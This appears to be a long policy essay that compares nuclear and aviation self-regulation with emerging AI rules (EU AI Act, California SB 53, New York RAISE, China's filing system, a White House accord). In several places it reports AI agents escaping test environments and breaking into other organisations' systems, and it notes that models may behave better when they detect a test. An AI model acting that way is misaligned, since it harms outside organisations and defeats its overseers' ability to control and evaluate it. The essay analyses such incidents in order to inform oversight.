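The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) described INPO's methods when it considered whether oil companies should copy them. At that time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two reviewing its findings. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who understood the plants as well as the operators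 did.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president showed the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner that evening, the president congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone. One chief executive said that this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

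Bad grades also cost sites money, because the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could see the grades and charged lower premiums to sites that did well. The insurer required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, and no company had ever tried the second option.

Peer pressure was not always enough. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, but it was not satisfied with the owner's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut in 1987. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism mattered because the plant could not restart without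 the consent of the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from Rees, call the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The industry's record improved greatly. The oil spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a radiation accident rate one sixth of that in the 1980s. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO achieved, because the NRC was active throughout and every company joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can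 be impartial.

INPO now faces a test from new companies that want to build small reactors. Of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others told Camacho it was too early to commit or that they might join later. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create problems for the whole industry.

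The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans fewer inspections, which its chairman justifies partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, is more intrusive than the NRC, and he is right. But at Peach Bottom INPO needed the NRC's power to close the plant, so a weaker NRC could weaken INPO too.

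### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do part of the work. Under a system it introduced in 2005, a manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA was supposed to review the riskier and more novel features itself.

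In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737 to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. The updated plane's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. Sensor failures triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

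In 2013, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 tasks in certifying the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites these figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general.

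According to the report, 39% of Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees who acted for the FAA, said in a November 2016 company survey that they had experienced "undue pressure". Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure of this kind. In 2013, one representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. CBS News reported that Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone if the FAA had required simulator training.

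Another representative did see the danger, and in 2016 he asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, which is what happened in both crashes. Boeing did not adequately change the design, and he did not tell the FAA because no rule required him to.

The FAA's own staff had similar complaints. In a 2020 survey, 56% of employees in its certification service said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. In several cases, FAA managers overruled their engineers and sided with Boeing. The committee called this regulatory capture.

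Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, defended the certification system at a House hearing in December 2019, saying that it "is not broken" but acknowledging that it could improve, Good Morning America reported. Some evidence supported him, since American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work. Flying can evidently be very safe under delegation, so the 737 MAX is better evidence against letting people under commercial pressure certify novel and dangerous features than against delegation in general.

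Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It made four changes that bear on the failures at Boeing:

- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and they may speak to the agency directly.
- Managers who interfere with those employees' work face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
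- The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The law dealt mainly with certification, but Boeing's factory was under pressure too. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, asked in 2018 for a pause in production because rushed work was becoming unsafe. He told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization". In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held the panel in place.

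### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

The three cases suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, regulation and insurance | Only partly, since Airbus can gain customers |
| Others can measure performance | Yes, but the codes set no level to reach | Yes | Only if the manufacturer discloses what it knows |
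| Poor performers pay a price | No | Yes | Small fines before the crashes |
| A credible regulator stands behind the rules | Not behind the codes | Yes | It had the power but seldom used it against Boeing |

A moderate accident at one AI lab may help its rivals. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a worried business customer could have moved to another developer the same day. Most nuclear power companies could not gain in this way because they had local monopolies and sold electricity at regulated prices. King and Lenox name weak competition as one reason for the success of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. INPO is therefore poor evidence that self-regulation can survive the competitive pressure AI executives describe.

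After a catastrophe, however, governments might restrict every lab, just as Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. That gives the labs a reason to watch one another, but they may not get a warning as mild as Three Mile Island first. The chemical companies also show that a shared threat can produce the wrong response. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving their reputation without reducing the harm. AI companies could do the same, and the industry's political spending suggests that some of them are.

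The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could track emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, which occur often enough to reveal a badly run plant long before it has a disaster. AI developers could track comparable measures, such as how often an agent leaves its test environment, how long staff take to notice, and how many known weaknesses remain unfixed. These figures would reveal less about the worst dangers than INPO's did, because reactors of a known design change slowly, whereas a lab may release several models between two INPO-style inspections. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave better when it detects a test.

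King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required every sizeable factory to report its emissions in the same form. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because each lab decides most of what it measures and publishes, and outsiders who score AI companies' promises rely largely on what the labs publish.

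**Sanctions.** Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, fewer than the 26 at INPO's private meeting of nuclear executives, so their chief executives could easily compare grades once a year. Amodei already relies on embarrassment to make rivals copy good practices. Producing the grades would be harder. Nuclear companies lend one another inspectors because they have few secrets to protect, whereas Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to keep its research methods from other developers. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets to be a similar obstacle in offshore drilling, and warned that companies would fear antitrust claims. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who do not work for any lab.

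The nuclear industry's use of insurance may be easier to copy. An insurer that covered several AI labs could charge a lab more if an inspector graded it badly, without revealing how any model works. But an AI developer that disliked the price could go without cover, which nuclear companies cannot simply do. Insurance also gives little protection against a loss larger than any insurer could pay.

No American agency has the power over AI labs that the NRC has over nuclear reactors, which need its licence to run. The government did take Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, so the labs know it can act. But occasional interventions don't give inspectors a regulator to whom they can routinely report problems that a company refuses to fix. The oil spill commission admired INPO but insisted that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. Its cautionary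 examples included coal ash, for which federal regulators had deferred to a voluntary industry plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

Boeing's case is a warning about the internal safety teams that six companies agreed to form under the White House Accord. Their members will work for the company whose products they check, as Boeing's representatives did, and some will see problems that outsiders miss. Their ability to act on those problems depends on whether they may report them outside the company without their manager's permission. Labs could give them that right immediately. Boeing had the 39% figure from its survey on undue pressure almost two years before the first crash. Labs could also survey their safety staff about such pressure every year and give the results to their boards and outside evaluators.

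## What do laws and government agreements add to self-regulation?

When the nuclear industry's own inspectors could not get a plant to improve, a federal regulator could shut it down. Frontier AI developers are subject to newer and mostly weaker rules. The European Union can fine them heavily, and China reviews chatbots before the public may use them. California requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and New York will soon do much the same. The White House has a signed agreement that is not legally binding. Most of these rules apply mainly after a company releases a model, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during testing.

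### The European Union's AI Act

Since August 2025, anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how it works, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do harm across the whole European market. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

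The EU's AI Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under this form of enforced self-regulation, a company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own safety framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and normally brings in outside evaluators. It also promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

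The Commission has been able to use its powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office's first targets are likely to be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies first gave the office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said these covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

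On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was still assessing the replies. Among other things, the Commission wants to know whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU.

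The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers doubt that it applies to incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This view has some support in the Act's preamble, under which developers of the riskiest models should manage the dangers throughout a model's life, but a preamble cannot override an exemption. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

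If the lawyers are right, EU law may not cover a lab's most dangerous work until the lab has a product to sell. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, might then have very few obligations under that law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Such a company must:

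- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who do.

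The third duty covers models that the public never sees, so SB 53 may turn out to be stronger than the European law in this respect. The last duty protects people who speak up but doesn't oblige them to. It would have helped the Boeing employee who saw the danger in the 737 MAX's software and had no duty to tell the regulator.

The duty to report incidents is narrow, because a critical safety incident usually requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had nothing to report under this law.

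Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high". According to the group, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it could also say what the wording was meant to require.

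New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $3 million for a second violation. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish a yearly report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions away before signing the act.

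In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei grouped these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported. He thought transparency had been the right approach while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but he now considered it insufficient.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

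A technical standard sets out the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk and puts a sample of at least 1,000 to the model, which must answer 90% of the sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials then review the file and may question the model themselves. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Regulators can order an unfiled service to stop, and officials in Chongqing have penalised small companies for offering unfiled services.

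These checks take place before release and carry a real sanction. But they mainly cover content the state forbids, above all challenges to its authority, along with discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A chatbot that would break into a stranger's network could still pass. The rules also exempt technology that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese lab's agent escaped during an internal test, the lab would be accountable under general cybersecurity law but not under the filing system.

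### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a company's promise and a law. The six companies signed it with the president, so a government can remind them of it, but no court can enforce it.

Part of the accord directly addresses the summer's incidents. The first of its four layers of control includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The accord therefore covers testing, which the European law may not.

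Stan lists the dates that the companies accepted in December:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors | 31 January 2027 |

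The deadlines are an improvement because on New Year's Day anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could meet all five with weak standards and a lenient auditor. The task force that agreed on the deadlines includes Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating two of the six companies, so at least one official on the task force has legal powers that the accord does not provide.

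Connor Martin finds nothing in the accord that compels a signatory to change its behaviour, he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. The law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, and he applies the same standard to the accord. In it, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

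Martin's second criticism would apply even if the accord were better drafted. Martin argues that the labs may not slow down even if they should, because their decision depends on whether a safety failure would hurt them more than falling behind. A dollar spent on making a model more obedient has to earn as much as a dollar spent on making it more capable, and the accord does not change that. Martin still sees promising ideas in the accord, including outside evaluators and board oversight.

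The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu reported that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Mascellino, the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that, the accord would be a useful starting point for the legislation.

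### Tom Wheeler's case for binding rules

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has argued at the Brookings Institution that AI needs more than self-regulation, partly because of competition. (Google, Amazon and Meta are among Brookings's donors.) In Brookings's *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin warned that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. This is the race to the bottom. Like Joseph Heath, Wheeler wants rules that remove the advantage of behaving badly.

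Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, an auditor may confirm that a lab's controls work as intended, but the lab decides what those controls should do. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

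Both points rest on a claim about authority. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler writes that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the rules for AI will be written by the people who hold that power or by democratic institutions that answer to the public. This claim does not depend on whether competition makes companies behave worse, which the experiments leave uncertain. It would hold even if every lab were careful, because the public would still have no say in how careful they were. But a legislature with the authority to make rules can still make bad ones, so the claim cannot show that any particular law would work.

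Several people have proposed something between self-regulation and a new government agency. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan in July 2026 for an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, federally supervised body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also wants the industry to write binding rules under government oversight. Such a body could punish its members, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could not do. Someone would also have to make membership compulsory, because a lab that disliked the rules could otherwise leave.

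### Objections to regulation, and the replies

Governments may not know enough to regulate frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable. A shortage of staff can also weaken a law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the office having enough staff to finish the tests on time.

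According to the same review, there are only about five frontier labs, and at that scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Five teams as large as the nuclear industry's inspection teams would need about 100 people. Even at $400,000 each, roughly what Dave Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs, their pay would total $40 million a year, less than donors promised METR in six months. The computing power would cost more, but the law could require the labs to supply it. A law could also change the default so that late tests delay a model's release.

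The slowness of legislation is harder to fix. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and admitted that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know now. Amodei compares policymakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. He thinks a detailed law written in 2023 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

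Legislators can write general duties into the law and leave the details to a document that experts can revise quickly, as the EU did with its code of practice. But a flexible code helps only if somebody can enforce it in time. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's AI Act had been in force for almost two years, and the Commission's power to enforce these duties was still weeks away.

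Even a quick, well-informed regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, discusses this risk, known as capture, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the White House to let the six signatories set up a body like FINRA. FINRA's thousands of members and its public-interest directors make it difficult for a few firms to control, but a body with six members would lack that protection. Nguyen would add banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and let them appeal to a government overseer when the companies ignore them. Capture is also a reason to keep several regulators, since a company that wins over one in Washington still has to deal with those in Sacramento and Brussels. Self-regulation does not avoid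 capture, because the companies control the rules from the start.

Rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. This criticism applies poorly to the existing American laws. A start-up with $50 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53, so the law burdens Anthropic and OpenAI more than smaller firms that might challenge them. However, a small company with a powerful model could be as dangerous as a large one. A threshold based only on a model's abilities would cover such a company, but it would also burden newcomers.

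In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that a government can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but that regulating AI's development is much harder. Researchers publish their knowledge, anyone can buy computing power, and no single jurisdiction can decide which capabilities exist. He concludes that some approaches to governance would be futile or worse, but not that governance is impossible.

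His argument is strong against a permanent ban in one country but weaker against rules about testing and reporting, which don't restrict capabilities and take little time to follow. Countries also have more leverage than his argument implies. The EU's law applies to any company that offers its models there, including Chinese ones, and the United States is home to the leading labs. China already makes its own companies wait for approval before they launch a chatbot, so American firms would not be the only ones to accept a delay. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit research, but it could help each side learn what a limit might need to cover.

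### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

In June Amodei proposed that the government treat frontier models like aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or government-authorised private inspectors could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

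In November he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Requirements to assess risks
2. Testing and auditing
3. Embedded evaluators
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. Pacing the frontier of AI

The first three have rough counterparts in the European code, the state laws or the accord. The fourth and fifth would go further by limiting work inside a lab before it had anything to release. Present rules are weakest at that stage, and measurement is most difficult. METR and Anthropic could not be sure whether Anthropic's research had more than doubled in speed, and under a legal speed limit that uncertainty would lead to a lawsuit.

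Unlike the June proposal, the draft bill that Politico published in October would have required the government to win in court before it could stop a model. This put the burden on the government, whereas an airline cannot fly a new aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino saw the court requirement as a safeguard, which is consistent with the protections Amodei asked for in June. But a court could also provide that safeguard by reviewing the government's decision afterwards, as Zvi Mowshowitz preferred.

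The other dispute is about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar them from going further. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, and Cimino defended this as part of a bargain for a strong national standard. A single national rule would spare developers from following fifty state rules, and could protect people in states that have no rules of their own.

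During bargaining, opponents in Congress could weaken the national standard but keep the pre-emption of state laws, which would leave the public with less protection than California provides now. A bill could prevent this by suspending state laws only after the federal regulator had staff and had begun testing models. If Anthropic's next draft included this condition, Cimino's explanation would be easier to believe.

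### One failed test under each set of rules

Suppose a large American lab is testing a new model that will first go on sale in two weeks. The model breaks out of its test environment and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. Fixing the problem properly would take two months, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

Under the White House Accord, the internal team should notice the failure and report it to the board's committee, and the auditor might later find that the controls did not work. The lab does not have to tell the government or delay the launch.

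In California, whether a lab can legally release a model that has escaped containment, without first fixing it, depends on the lab's published framework. If the framework forbids this, the release is illegal. The lab could publish a weaker framework first, as long as it explained why. The escape itself may not count as a critical safety incident. New York's law will work in much the same way from January.

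In the EU, the lab may claim the research exemption for the escape but not for the launch. Once the model is on sale there, the lab must be able to show that it assessed and reduced the danger, and the Commission can test the model, restrict it or order its withdrawal. These powers mostly apply after the release. The lab might also launch in the United States on time and in Europe two months later. The delay would protect Europeans from misuse by people in Europe, but not from an attack that began in the United States.

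China's rules would require the lab to make a filing before offering the model to the public there. An assessor would ask the model many questions about forbidden content but might never learn of the escape. Under Amodei's June proposal, which no legislature has passed, an outside tester would examine the model for loss of control, and the government could block its release until the lab had fixed the model.

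The penalties for ignoring these rules vary widely. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Reuters figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations article. A European fine of 3% would have been about $138 million, less than a tenth of what the company paid authors for pirated books. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.02% of that revenue. Martin's question is whether failure costs more than falling behind. By that test, the California penalty is too small to matter by itself, and even the European fine might cost less than a two-month delay. A European order to withdraw the model would cost far more than either penalty.

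| | Who writes the rule? | Who checks? | What access do they have? | What can a breach cost? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company allows | Embarrassment | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The state sets the duties and the company writes the framework | State officials | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation | The company |
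| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state and the company, as in California | A new state office | Similar documents, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The company |
| EU AI Act | The EU sets the duties, a code adds detail, and the company writes the framework | The AI Office | Documents on demand, and the model itself | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
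| China's filing rules | The state | The company first, then the internet regulator | The company's assessment, and the model itself | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | The internet regulator, before a public launch |
| Amodei's June proposal (not law) | Congress | A public agency or authorised private inspectors | The model, through compulsory tests | A blocked or reversed release | The government |
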